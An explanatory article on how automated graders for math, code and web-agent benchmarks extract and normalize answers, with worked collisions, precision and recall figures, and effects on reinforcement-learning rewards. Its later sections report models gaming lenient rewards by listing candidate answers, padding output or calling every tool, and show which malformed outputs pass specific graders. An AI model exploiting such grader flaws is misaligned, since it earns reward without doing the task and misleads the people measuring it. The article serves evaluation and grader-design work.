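# Weak equality checks and answer matching in automated graders

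## How an automated grader decides that an answer is correct

An automated grader is a program that marks a language model's output correct or incorrect. Developers use graders to score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and to train models, with each verdict as a reward. Papers about training usually call the grader a verifier. Most graders for mathematics and code check whether the model's output agrees with a stored reference answer, which is the correct answer or expected value for the task.

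A math grader compares the final answer in the model's response with a reference answer. A code grader runs the model's program and compares its return value or printed output with an expected value. An incorrect output can sometimes pass either comparison even when the reference is right.

### A math answer

Suppose a model's output ends with the sentence `So the total is $1,250.00.` and the reference answer is `1250`. A program needs several steps to accept this answer, which a teacher would accept at a glance.

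Grading begins with answer extraction, which picks out the part of the output to compare, here `$1,250.00`. The grader ignores everything else, including the working, the wording, and any other numbers the model mentioned. Designers want this because countless explanations can lead to the same correct answer, and no stored reference could match them all. They often make extraction easier by telling the model where to put its answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *GSM8K* evaluation, which uses a well-known set of grade-school word problems, instructs the model to end with a line beginning with "ANSWER:". The GSM8K grader in the training library XTuner ignores all but the last 300 characters of the output because, according to a comment in the code, searching long text is slow and the answer usually comes at the end.

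The grader then normalizes both answers, which means rewriting them in a common form. For instance, it may delete currency signs, thousands separators and closing punctuation, which leaves `1250.00`. This removes the currency and the distinction between commas that group digits and commas used for other purposes. Neither matters for this problem, and graders that skip normalization reject correct answers over trivial formatting differences. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four math graders and found that two of them rejected `\frac{1}{2}` (the typesetting code for one half) when a period followed it. Both were configurations of Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used open-source grader.

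`1250.00` and `1250` are different strings, so many graders convert answers into mathematical objects before comparing them. Math-Verify does this with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Conversion discards notation so that `1250`, `1250.00` and `2500/2` all count as equal, but the comparison then can't show whether an answer followed an instruction such as "give your answer to two decimal places".

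The grader then compares the two answers. Exact equality is enough for 1250, but it works badly for long decimals. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, CORE-Bench, whose grader penalized "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The usual remedy is a tolerance, the largest difference at which two numbers still count as equal. Some graders also have several kinds of comparison. The one in *Omni-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to reason with images and text, tries a numeric match if both answers look like numbers, then a symbolic match for mathematical expressions, then a cautious text match for everything else.

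The grader outputs a single bit, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. It doesn't record how close a rejected answer came or which rule an accepted answer satisfied. Developers tolerate this because bits are easy to average into a score and to use as rewards.

Real graders often do less than this. Oumi, an open-source training platform, has a short GSM8K grader adapted from ByteDance's training library verl. In strict mode, the grader looks for four hash signs followed by a number, deletes any commas from the number, and tests whether the result is identical to the reference string. Our sentence has no hash signs, so it scores zero. The "flexible" mode takes the last number in the text instead, but it keeps the comma and the sentence's full stop, so it compares `1,250.00.` with `1250` and also marks the correct answer wrong.

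### A code answer

Now suppose the task is to write a Python function `total_cost` that adds up a list of prices, and the grader contains this test:

`assert total_cost([500, 750]) == 1250`

The grader first extracts the code from the model's output, dropping any surrounding explanation. It loads the code, calls the function on the list `[500, 750]`, and gets an object back. Python then evaluates `==` between that object and 1250. The test passes if the result is true; otherwise, the `assert` statement raises an error and the test fails. Some code graders instead capture the text that a program prints and compare it with an expected text.

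A grader that runs the function ignores its source code and judges only the returned value. A loop, a call to Python's built-in `sum` and a recursive solution therefore get the same verdict if they return the same value. Designers want this for the same reason that math graders ignore the working. Anthropic advises them to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because models regularly find valid approaches that the designers never anticipated. The `==` operator also ignores some differences between values. In Python, `1250 == 1250.0` is true even though one is an integer and the other a floating-point number, and most people who write such a test would want it to be true.

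A real coding benchmark runs many such tests per task. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model bug reports from public Python projects and runs each project's test suite on the proposed fix. The fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and no previously passing test fails. The checks in such a suite are often assertions like those shown above.

### What the grader accepts

A grader's *accepted set* for a task is the set of all outputs it would mark correct, including outputs that no model has written yet. Ideally, this set would contain exactly the correct outputs. An incorrect output inside the set is a *false positive*, and a correct output outside it is a *false negative*.

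"Correct" here means that the final answer or returned value is right. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of grader errors, that this definition is a choice, since a designer who also cares about valid reasoning would count a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive.

A *weak comparison* accepts some incorrect outputs even when the reference answer is right. For example, with the reference `1250`, Oumi's strict mode accepts an output ending in `#### 12,50`, which is how much of Europe writes 12.5, because it deletes the comma before comparing. The same mode rejects `#### 1250.00`, which is correct. A comparison can therefore be both strict and weak, rejecting correct answers while accepting incorrect ones.

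Three other faults let incorrect outputs pass, and they need different repairs. If the stored reference is wrong, say `1350` in our example, even a perfect comparison will accept wrong answers and reject right ones. If the tests cover too few inputs, a function that returns 1250 whatever the prices are will pass the assertion above. The comparison is working correctly in that case, since 1250 is the right value for the one input tested. Finally, the check may not depend on the answer's content. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a program returning only empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some tasks were deliberately impossible and doing nothing counted as handling them properly.

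### Counting the mistakes

Researchers usually summarize a grader's errors with two fractions. *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are in fact correct. *Recall* is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts. Here are invented counts for 1,000 outputs, 600 of them correct:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 540 | 60 (false negatives) | 600 |
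| Incorrect output | 8 (false positives) | 392 | 400 |
| Total | 548 | 452 | 1,000 |

Precision is 540/548, or 98.5%, and recall is 540/600, or 90%. The false-positive rate, the share of incorrect outputs that pass, is 8/400, or 2%. The false-negative rate, the share of correct outputs that fail, is 60/600, or 10%.

Precision depends on the model as well as the grader. If the same grader, with the same two error rates, checks a weaker model that gets only 100 of 1,000 problems right, it accepts 90 correct outputs and 18 incorrect ones, and precision drops to 83%. A precision figure therefore means little unless we know which model produced the outputs.

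Precision and the false-positive rate are both measured on answers that a particular model produced, but a comparison is weak if it would accept wrong answers, whether or not that model writes them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured precision of about 99% or better for three popular rule-based math graders, on answers from one strong model. This is good evidence that the model rarely wrote a wrong answer that would pass, but much weaker evidence that few such answers exist.

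Xin's audit tests graders on constructed answers. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that provably either keep or change their meaning. If the grader rejects an answer whose meaning is unchanged, that is a certain false negative, and if it accepts one whose meaning has changed, that is a certain false positive. No person has to judge the cases, and the method reaches parts of the accepted set that sampled outputs might never cover. It does not measure how often a real model would produce these answers.

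### Why designers add leniency

Every step that discards information enlarges the set of accepted answers, but designers use such steps because correct answers come in too many forms for an exact match. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, so both must pass. Huang and colleagues give harder cases that rule-based graders got wrong. In one, the reference answer to a problem about an angle was π/4 and the model answered 45°. In another, the reference used the compact symbol for the number of ways of choosing 4 things from *n*, and the model wrote that number out as a fraction.

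Even an "exact match" check usually allows some differences. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* defines it as matching a predefined answer, typically after ignoring differences in whitespace and capitalization. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers who train or test models on its platform, warns that a strict text check under-rewards a model that submits `1` where the reference has `1.0`. It also offers a looser check that passes any output containing the reference. That check would pass our sentence if it read "So the total is 1250 dollars", but it would also pass `11250`.

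A strict grader can reject many correct answers. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how Hugging Face re-graded all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard in February 2025. The old grader required each answer to appear in a fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Models that phrased their conclusion differently got no credit. Others lost points in conversion, because the old grader could not parse intervals or matrices, or in comparison, where it counted 1/3 and 0.333333 as different and did not match `k = 1` to the answer 1. With Math-Verify, the average model got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems (4.66 percentage points). Scores for the DeepSeek family almost tripled, because those models usually put answers inside a `\boxed{}` command that the old grader could not extract.

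These gains are strong evidence that the old grader was flawed. They do not measure how weak the new grader is, because Hugging Face counted the extra answers it accepted but did not report how many of those were wrong.

Graders use different criteria, so the same answer can pass one and fail another. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) ran several graders on the same answers. In one case the reference was a list of ten integers, and the model gave all ten but split them between two boxes. A strict script and the Math-Verify library rejected the answer, while a more lenient script from verl and OpenAI's o3 model, acting as judge, accepted it. The result can also depend on which packages are installed. The math reward in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library tests symbolic equivalence if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise compares strings.

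### When a model trains on the verdicts

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, is a method of training a model on rewards that a grader computes from the model's own outputs. The name comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular with its R1 model. For each problem the model writes a group of responses, often eight or more. The grader gives each one a reward *r* of 1 or 0. In the common algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), each response then receives an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group:

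$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. The model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

If the grader accepts one response out of eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted response has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Because the advantage depends only on the rewards, a false positive is reinforced as strongly as a correct answer would be. If one of the seven rejected responses was correct, the model becomes less likely to write it again.

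This is why a grader's mistakes matter more in training than in scoring. On a benchmark, the eight false positives in the table above inflate the score by 0.8 percentage points but don't change the model. In training, each one makes similar outputs more likely in the next round, where they can earn the reward again. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They found that these errors can stall learning or make it collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

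For scoring, Math-Verify repairs malformed notation, such as reading `frac13` as 1/3. For rewards, Hugging Face's instructions recommend turning this repair off, so that the model is rewarded only if it writes a fully valid answer.

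## Picking the answer out of the output

A grader must locate the answer in the output before it can normalize or compare it. Most extraction rules are regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the text to look for. They match only the form of the text, so they can extract an incidental number or a discarded candidate answer.

### The rules in use

Under the most explicit rule, the grader reads only a marked slot in the output. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}` (a typesetting command that draws a frame), between a pair of tags, or after a marker such as `####`.

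A looser rule searches for a phrase such as "the answer is" and takes what follows. This goes wrong when the phrase introduces a calculation. A rule that takes the first number after the phrase gets 3 from "the answer is 3 × 5 = 15". Another common rule takes the last number in the text. It works without any special format, but it gets 2 from "The total is 15, which I checked in 2 ways".

Multiple-choice graders look for a letter. *ABCD* (2026), a paper on bias in multiple-choice testing, describes the rules of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. The grader first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If its earlier attempts fail, it takes the last standalone capital letter in that range. A reply ending "this suggests a lack of vitamin C" counts as option C. The pronoun "I" also qualifies, so "Both look plausible and I can't choose" counts as option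 I. In *ABCD*'s tests, which used its own version of these rules, about 98% of outputs from most models fitted the expected format, so a last-resort rule would decide few verdicts for those models.

Graders often chain several rules and use the first one that finds something. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a module adapted from the official evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math, has three steps:

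1. If the output contains a box, read the last one.
2. Otherwise, take the text after the first "the answer is" or "final answer is".
3. Otherwise, take the last number.

The program therefore uses the last box when there are several, but the first phrase. For example, an output might have no box and begin with the line "Perhaps the answer is 12." followed by the line "On checking, the answer is 15." The program extracts 12, so it rejects the output if the reference is 15 and accepts it if the reference is 12, even though the model withdrew that answer.

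Math-Verify orders its patterns from the most specific format to the most general and, within each pattern, tries the last match first. It returns the first match that it can convert into a mathematical object, so it can return an earlier answer if the last one doesn't parse. Hugging Face warns against adding a search for option letters to these patterns, because it will often match a stray A, B, C or D in the text.

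Some extraction chains end with a language model. The one in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five patterns for option letters, then gives GPT-4o mini the question and the reply and asks it to name the chosen letter. If the model names one, it overrides the pattern match. The override matters because the first pattern, as printed, captures whatever letter follows the word "answer" and a space, so it extracts D from "The answer depends on the temperature".

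### How far the extractor moves a score

Since the model's outputs can be saved and graded again, it is easy to measure what the extractor contributes to a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B once on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and applied three extraction rules to the same text:

| Extraction rule | Marked correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
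| Number after the four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrase or equals sign, then last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The strict rule missed answers that were not at the marker. The phrase rule did far worse because its patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic. Verma recommends checking any extractor against a hand-labeled sample, and doesn't conclude that taking the last number is the best rule in general.

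In this experiment the bad extractor lowered the score. This is what usually happens in mathematics, because a wrongly extracted number rarely equals the reference. A wrong extraction is more likely to pass on multiple-choice questions, since with four options a stray letter unrelated to the question matches the reference about one time in four.

The differences can be larger still when the prompt asks for one format and the model has learned another. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) used a prompt that asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned in training to put its answers in `\boxed{}`. The post graded 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in three ways. A grader that looked only for the "Answer:" line in the last 300 characters gave a score of 18.55%. Adding a fallback to `\boxed{}`, with the comparison unchanged,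 raised the score to 78.15%. Math-Verify, which extracts answers differently and also tests algebraic equivalence, gave 96.35%. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the three scores were 35.05%, 71.73% and 94.53%.

A change in format can also look like a change in ability. The same post compares the two graders' scores for Qwen3-8B before and after 100 steps of CRISP, a training method that shortens a model's reasoning. After training, the shorter responses used plainer notation and followed the "Answer:" instruction more often. Accuracy rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the first grader. It fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify, partly because that grader could not extract some unboxed answers, such as names and option letters.

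*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* fixed this by running Math-Verify twice, once normally and once on the text after "Answer:", and accepting the response if either run succeeded. This recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses, or 3.23 points, and nearly erased the apparent decline. The fix is a small *rule cascade*, a series of rules in which a response passes if it satisfies any one of them. A response with 12 in its box and 15 on its "Answer:" line would pass whether the reference answer was 12 or 15. The post does not count responses whose two answers disagree. They may be rare, since many of the trained model's responses had no box, but CRISP also uses this grader to filter responses during training.

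### Two different answers in one output

Suppose an output reads:

`This gives \boxed{12}. On checking, I get \boxed{15}.`

A grader can treat the two boxes in at least four ways:

| Rule | What it compares | If the reference is 15 | If the reference is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 12 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Last match | 15 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Any match | 12 and 15 | Accepts | Accepts |
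| Reject conflicts | Nothing | Rejects | Rejects |

The last-match rule works on this output because the second box corrects the first. It would fail on `The total is \boxed{15}. Without the delivery fee it would be \boxed{12}.`, where the first box holds the answer. Neither first match nor last match distinguishes a correction from an aside. The any-match rule accepts the output whichever of the two numbers is the reference answer, and at least one of those acceptances must be a false positive.

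Many graders take the last match. *GRASP* (2026), which trains search agents, treats the last of several answer spans as the agent's final answer. *SEPAL* (2026) takes the last match within the highest-priority group of patterns. If nothing matches, it returns an invalid result, whereas MMLU-Pro would fall back on a stray letter. SEPAL's test suite includes outputs that mention "yes" or "no" in their reasoning without giving either as the answer.

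### Substring matching

Some graders skip extraction and count an output as correct if the reference appears anywhere in it. WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites, does this with its `must_include` rule, as described in *WebChoreArena* (2025). *Surfer 2* (2025) counts 176 WebArena tasks that use `must_include` and 45 that use exact match.

Designers like substring matching because it accepts "The capital is Paris." when the reference is `Paris`, with no need for a fixed format. But it also accepts these outputs:

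- "Paris, Lyon or Marseille", which lists candidates.
- "It is not Paris", which denies the reference answer.
- "Nigeria" when the reference is `Niger`, or "14" when the reference is `4`, because the reference sits inside a longer word or number.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues developed from a study of 17 benchmarks, has three items that cover these dangers or similar ones. A benchmark that uses substring matching should handle negation, withstand an agent that systematically lists every possible answer, and have reference answers too complex to guess. WebArena failed all three items when they assessed it.

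On τ-bench, they compared the agent that returns only empty responses with one that outputs all the data in the database:

| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

Most of the 40% overestimate that the paper attributes to letting agents list every answer has another cause, since the agent that did nothing already passed 38%. Substring matching accounts for the difference between the rows, which is 2 points on airline tasks and 3.6 on retail tasks. The additional tasks passed through substring matching required text that appeared word for word in the database, or something as short as "4".

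For WebArena, Zhu and colleagues estimate that scores are 1.4 to 5.2 points too high. This range doesn't isolate substring matching either, because it includes errors by a language-model judge. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post presenting the checklist, opens with the best-known example, in which the judge accepted an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes" although the right answer was 63 minutes. A substring check for "63" would have rejected that answer.

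### What hedging earns

A *hedged answer* is an output that offers several different answers or commits to none. Whether hedging pays depends on the extraction rule. Take a model that gives its three likeliest answers to a question probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and assume that these probabilities are accurate. If it submits only the first, it earns 0.4 on average. Only one of the three can be right, so under any match or substring matching a list of all three earns

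$$0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9.$$

The model's knowledge hasn't changed, but over 1,000 such questions it would be expected to pass about 900 instead of 400.

Last match removes this gain because only the final candidate counts. The best the model can do is put its most likely answer last and score 0.4, while listing the candidates in random order would score 0.3. But last match doesn't penalize a list that ends with the most likely answer. It also doesn't help if the model puts the whole list in one slot, as in `\boxed{12, 15, 18}`, because the result then depends on how the grader cleans up and compares that text.

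Question-answering systems often use a partial score, F1, that balances two quantities: how much of the reference the answer contains, and how much of the answer belongs to the reference. In the version used for training search agents, it is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. With one-word answers, a list of two that includes the right one scores 2/3, and a list of three scores 1/2. The expected scores are:

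| Rule | Likeliest answer only | Two likeliest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any match or substring | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Last match, likeliest answer last | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| F1, one-word answers | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reject conflicts | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

F1 reduces the reward for hedging but does not eliminate it here. Listing two bare candidates still has a higher expected score than giving one, because the second is more than half as likely to be correct as the first. Adding the word "or" between them would lower the expected score to 0.35, below that of the single answer.

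### Models trained on lenient matching

Several teams have trained search agents, models that look up information before answering, on rewards that check whether the answer contains the reference. *MaskSearch* (2025) has the clearest report of hedging. Its first reward was token-level recall, the share of the reference's tokens (words or pieces of words) that appear in the answer. The model learned to add large amounts of irrelevant information, which did not lower its reward.

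The team then subtracted a penalty for length:

$$R = \text{recall} - 0.2 \cdot \min\left(\max\left(\log_2\frac{|y|}{8\,|y^*|},\,0\right),\,4\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the model's answer and $|y^*|$ is the length of the reference. The penalty begins when the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference, and it grows by 0.2 with each further doubling. If the reference is one word, the model can therefore list about eight one-word candidates without penalty. The answers became much shorter, but the team observed that the model still exploited the reward by listing candidates.

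A third run, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge supplying the reward, beat the other two by 34.71 and 19.48 points. A Qwen 72B model also produced these scores, which favors the run trained to satisfy such a judge, so the size of the gap is less certain than the enumeration.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports similar behavior in preliminary experiments but gives no numbers. The model wrote excessively long answers to increase its chance of including the correct one, so the team switched the reward to F1. The paper calls the original reward "exact match", but a true exact match would reject those long answers. The behavior is consistent with a check for whether the answer contains the reference.

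A controlled comparison gives a milder picture. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B with three different rewards and tested the results on three question-answering benchmarks. The "average" column counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference, and the other column requires an exact match on one benchmark, HotpotQA:

| Training reward | Average, contains reference | HotpotQA, exact match |
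|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 39.7 | 55.0 |
| Contains reference | 59.5 | 53.4 |
| F1 | 60.6 | 58.0 |

The model trained on the "contains" reward often wrote long responses that padded the correct answer with extraneous information. It trailed the F1 model by only 1.1 points on average, though a "contains" test doesn't penalize padding. On HotpotQA, the gap grew to 4.6 points under exact match. The strict reward did worst on average, so replacing a lenient match with an exact one may hurt performance more than hedging would have.

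An answer can be longer than the reference without hedging. In *SanSi* (2026), training raised the share of answers that contained the reference plus further words from 2.0% to 17.5%. Most of the additions were harmless, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for the film "Dr. Socrates". The grader marked 95.6% of these longer answers as correct and 1.2% as hedged. Under every reward tested, at most 0.7% of all answers were hedged.

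The incentive to list everything also appears outside question answering. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a chemistry agent to choose the right software tools. When the reward measured only recall, the share of the required tools that the agent called, the agent learned to call every tool, and its F1 score for tool choice was 32.82. Rewards that also penalized unnecessary calls raised the score to as much as 95.38. The team skipped the usual warm-up training on examples so that any flaw in the reward would show clearly, and a model with that training might have called fewer unnecessary tools.

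### Repairs and what they reject

The simplest fix is to have the model put its answer in one marked place and ignore the rest of the output. Hugging Face recommends telling the model to box its answer and giving boxes the highest priority in extraction. This keeps the grader from mistaking stray numbers and letters for the answer, but it rejects correct answers from models that don't follow the format. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often regular expressions failed to extract an answer from multiple-choice replies. The failure rate never exceeded 3.6% on six benchmarks for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, but it reached 47.4% on MMLU-Pro for the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 and 98.7% on an easy science test for the smallest EuroLLM model.

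Not all of those failures hide a correct answer. In a Korean-language evaluation, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used an extractor that looked for a boxed answer and had fallback patterns. The paper examined 160 responses that the extractor could not parse and found a valid answer in only two.

A stricter comparison doesn't have to reject more correct answers if the task tells the agent what format the grader expects. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes how WebArena-Verified, a revision of WebArena, tells agents what structure to return and then applies an exact match suited to the type of data. *WebArena Verified* reports that the whole revision, which also repaired faulty tasks, reduced false negatives by about 11% for the agent tested.

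A second repair is to reject outputs with conflicting answers. The grader should normalize the candidates first, so that a response with both 1/2 and 0.5 in boxes still passes. Even then, it will reject a response that corrects 12 to 15, or one that splits a correct list between two boxes, as happened with the ten integers in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. *GRASP* uses a much weaker safeguard, capping the answer reward at 0.25 when a response has more than ten opening or closing answer tags.

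A grader should also count rejected outputs as wrong. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked its extractor by hand on 500 responses and found a success rate of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.9%. Contradictory answers made up 47% of the extraction failures. The paper left unparseable responses out of its accuracy figures, which is harmless when they are this rare. But this policy would let a model raise its score by contradicting itself whenever it was unsure, because its hardest questions would drop out of the average.

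Designers can make substring matching stricter by requiring whole words. *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, does this so that `10` doesn't match "100". Under the usual definition of a word boundary, the rule still finds `10` in "10.5", because a period ends a word, and it rejects the correct answer "10km", because no boundary separates the number from the unit. *TimeWarp* also has a `must_exclude` check for text that should not appear. Such a check can catch an output that lists several candidate answers, but one that forbids "Lyon" also rejects "Paris, not Lyon".

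A reference answer that is too specific to guess makes an agent less likely to pass by chance, as it could with a reference like "4". An agent that outputs the whole database still passes, because its output contains the longer reference too. Specific references also lead to more correct paraphrases being marked wrong, as when a check for "63 minutes" fails "1 hour and 3 minutes".

*Surfer 2* replaced WebArena's string matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, partly to penalize wrong answers that substring matching had accepted. But a judge can also be lenient if its instructions allow it. The reward prompt in *Glance-or-Gaze* (2026) tells the judge to accept any range that contains the reference answer, so "1990-2000" passes when the answer is 1995.

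## Text clean-up that makes different answers identical

After extracting an answer, a grader usually normalizes it. The code that does this, or normalizer, is a function *N* that takes one string and returns another. For an extracted answer *x* and a reference *r*, the grader tests whether

$$N(x) = N(r)$$

A *collision* is a pair of answers with different meanings and the same normalized form. A normalizer that deletes all punctuation turns `-5` into `5`, so the grader accepts either answer when the other is the reference.

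Cleaning up text can keep a grader from rejecting correct answers over formatting. In Xin's audit, a text normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project accepted 95.2% of answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning. Math-Verify, which parses answers instead of only tidying them, accepted 79.9% in its default setup. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of its wrongful rejections, often a full stop or line break at the end.

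Xin also gave the graders numbers that were off by one, and the DeepSeek-Math normalizer rejected all of them. This is weak evidence that the normalizer has no collisions, because changing 1250 to 1251 changes a digit, and clean-up rules don't normally delete digits. A test for collisions has to change the characters that the normalizer deletes.

### How much a deletion lets in

The effect of a deletion rule on the accepted set can be calculated. Suppose a normalizer deletes any of *d* characters, and the normalized reference is *n* characters long. The number of accepted answers that contain exactly *k* deletable characters is

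$$\binom{n+k}{k}\, d^k$$

because those characters can sit in any *k* of the *n* + *k* positions. Python's standard list of punctuation has 32 characters. If the reference is `3/4`, its normalized form is `34`, and 3 × 32 = 96 strings with one punctuation mark pass. One of them is the reference itself. Most of the others, like `3@4`, are nonsense that no model would write, but `3.4`, `3:4` and `-34` are all plausible answers to some question. Plain `34` passes too.

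Lower-casing doubles the number of accepted strings for each letter in the answer. The chess move `Bxc4` has three letters, so it has eight capitalizations. Two of them are real moves, a bishop capture (`Bxc4`) and a pawn capture (`bxc4`).

The danger of text clean-up depends on whether the deleted characters can carry meaning in the kind of answer being graded, and much less on how many strings the grader accepts. Adding stray punctuation or capitals to `Paris`, for example, produces thousands of accepted strings, but none of them names a different city.

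### Deletion rules in math graders

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) contains a normalizer that computes rewards for reinforcement learning. It comes from the training library verl and consists almost entirely of deletions. Each one joins some answers that belong together and others that don't:

| What the code deletes | Rightly joined | Wrongly joined | Form of the wrong pair |
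|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces | `x + 1` and `x+1` | `1 1/2` and `11/2` | `11/2` |
| "a" or "an" before a space | `a triangle` and `triangle` | `2a + b` and `2 + b` | `2+b` |
| Unit words | `5 feet` and `5` | `5 dollars` and `5 cents` | `5` |
| The `\overline` command | `\overline{AB}` and `AB` | `0.\overline{3}` and `0.3` | `0.3` |
| Everything up to the last equals sign | `x = 5` and `5` | `x <= 5` and `x >= 5` | `5` |
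| Text outside the first pair of dollar signs | `the value is $3$` and `3` | `-$3$` and `$3$` | `3` |
| Commas, if only digits remain | `1,250` and `1250` | `2, 3` and `23` | `23` |

An overline means the digit below it repeats forever, so the fourth wrong pair is one third and three tenths. The dollar signs in the sixth row are LaTeX markers that enclose mathematics, and the code drops a minus sign placed just outside them. The same rule reduces `$3$ or $5$` to `3`, so the code accepts a hedged answer whenever the first candidate is right.

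The article rule also makes the grader reject correct answers. It deletes the letter "a" when a space follows it, so it changes `2a + b` but not `2a+b`. The two are the same expression, and deleting only the spaces would have made them match.

The code also deletes unit words wherever they occur. Its list includes "square", "points", "edges" and "students", along with "sue" and "childrentickets", which look like leftovers from particular problems. If a question asks for the name of a shape and the reference is `square`, the normalized reference is an empty string. The answer "students" also becomes empty, so it gets the full reward.

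ModelScope avoids that case because its normalizer keeps a unit if deleting it would leave nothing. But its list of "units", which according to a comment in the code comes mainly from the MathQA dataset, includes many words that aren't units, such as "increase" and "decrease", "profit" and "loss", "east" and "west", and "am" and "pm". As a result, `$20 profit` and `$20 loss` become the same answer. The list also includes single letters such as "m" and "s", so the algebraic answer `m + 5` becomes `+5` and passes if the reference is `5`. The code also deletes dollar and percent signs, which correctly matches `$20` with `20` when the question asks for dollars but wrongly matches `$20` with `20%`.

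Two clean-up steps can also combine to make different answers identical when neither step would do so alone. ModelScope's normalizer strips the outer brackets from a pair of coordinates, and its number parser later deletes commas. If the answer and the reference are both in boxes, the points `(1, 23)` and `(12, 3)` both become 123. With the brackets in place, the parser could not have read either point as a number.

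Deleting LaTeX commands is risky because some only affect appearance and others are operators. The MATH benchmark code in AISBench, an evaluation toolkit, deletes `\left` and `\right`, which only change the size of brackets. It also replaces `\le` (less than or equal to) with `<`, so `x \le 5` matches `x < 5` even though only the first includes 5. A second version of its comparison deletes the multiplication dot. This correctly matches `2\cdot x` with `2x`, but it also turns `2\cdot 3` into `23`. The same version deletes the word "and", so `5 and 7` matches `57`.

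The default version assumes that words inside LaTeX's `\text{}` are units, as in `5\text{ cm}`. It deletes everything from `\text{ ` onwards, so `5\text{ or }7` becomes `5`. According to a comment in the code, this form appears only with units, "at least in the val set". The validation set can justify using the rule to clean reference answers, but a model may write `\text{ ` before something other than a unit.

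AISBench also tries several combinations of clean-up and accepts the answer if any of them produces a match. This is another rule cascade, so including a strict normalizer doesn't prevent the false matches that a loose one produces.

### GAIA's three branches

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced 466 questions for AI assistants that typically require web browsing, reading files or several steps of reasoning. Each has one short answer, which may be a number, a few words or a list, so the answers are more varied than those in a math benchmark. Grading is by "quasi exact match", with a clean-up that depends on the type of the reference answer.

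GAIA's scoring function chooses between three branches by looking at the reference:

1. If Python can convert the reference to a number, the function deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the model's answer, converts it to a number and tests for exact equality.
2. Otherwise, if the reference contains a comma or semicolon, the function splits both answers at those characters. The lists must have the same length, and it compares them item by item. It treats numeric items as in the first branch. For text items, it deletes whitespace and ignores capitalization but keeps punctuation.
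3. Otherwise, the function treats the reference as a single string. It deletes all whitespace and all 32 punctuation characters from both answers, converts them to lower case and tests whether they are identical.

Here is one example for each branch. The first two references appear in the paper, and the third is invented:

| Reference | Branch | A wrong answer that passes | A reasonable answer that fails |
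|---|---|---|---|
| `90` | Number | `90%` | `90 participants` |
| `White; 5876` | List | `White; 5876%` | `White; 5,876` |
| `O+` | String | `O-` | `O positive` |

The number branch has the fewest collisions, because converting text to a number preserves the minus sign and the decimal point. In an example from the paper, GPT-4 answers `$89706.00` where the reference is `89706.00`, and the grader correctly accepts it. The grader would also accept `89706%`, though a model is unlikely to write that when asked for a dollar amount.

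This branch also fails when the reference answer is infinity. When the function can't read the model's answer as a number, it substitutes infinity, on the assumption that no reference will equal it. But Python accepts the word "infinity" as a number, so if the reference were "infinity", "I don't know" would pass, as would any other text that isn't a number. GAIA's answers are unlikely to be infinite, but someone could easily reuse the function for calculus problems.

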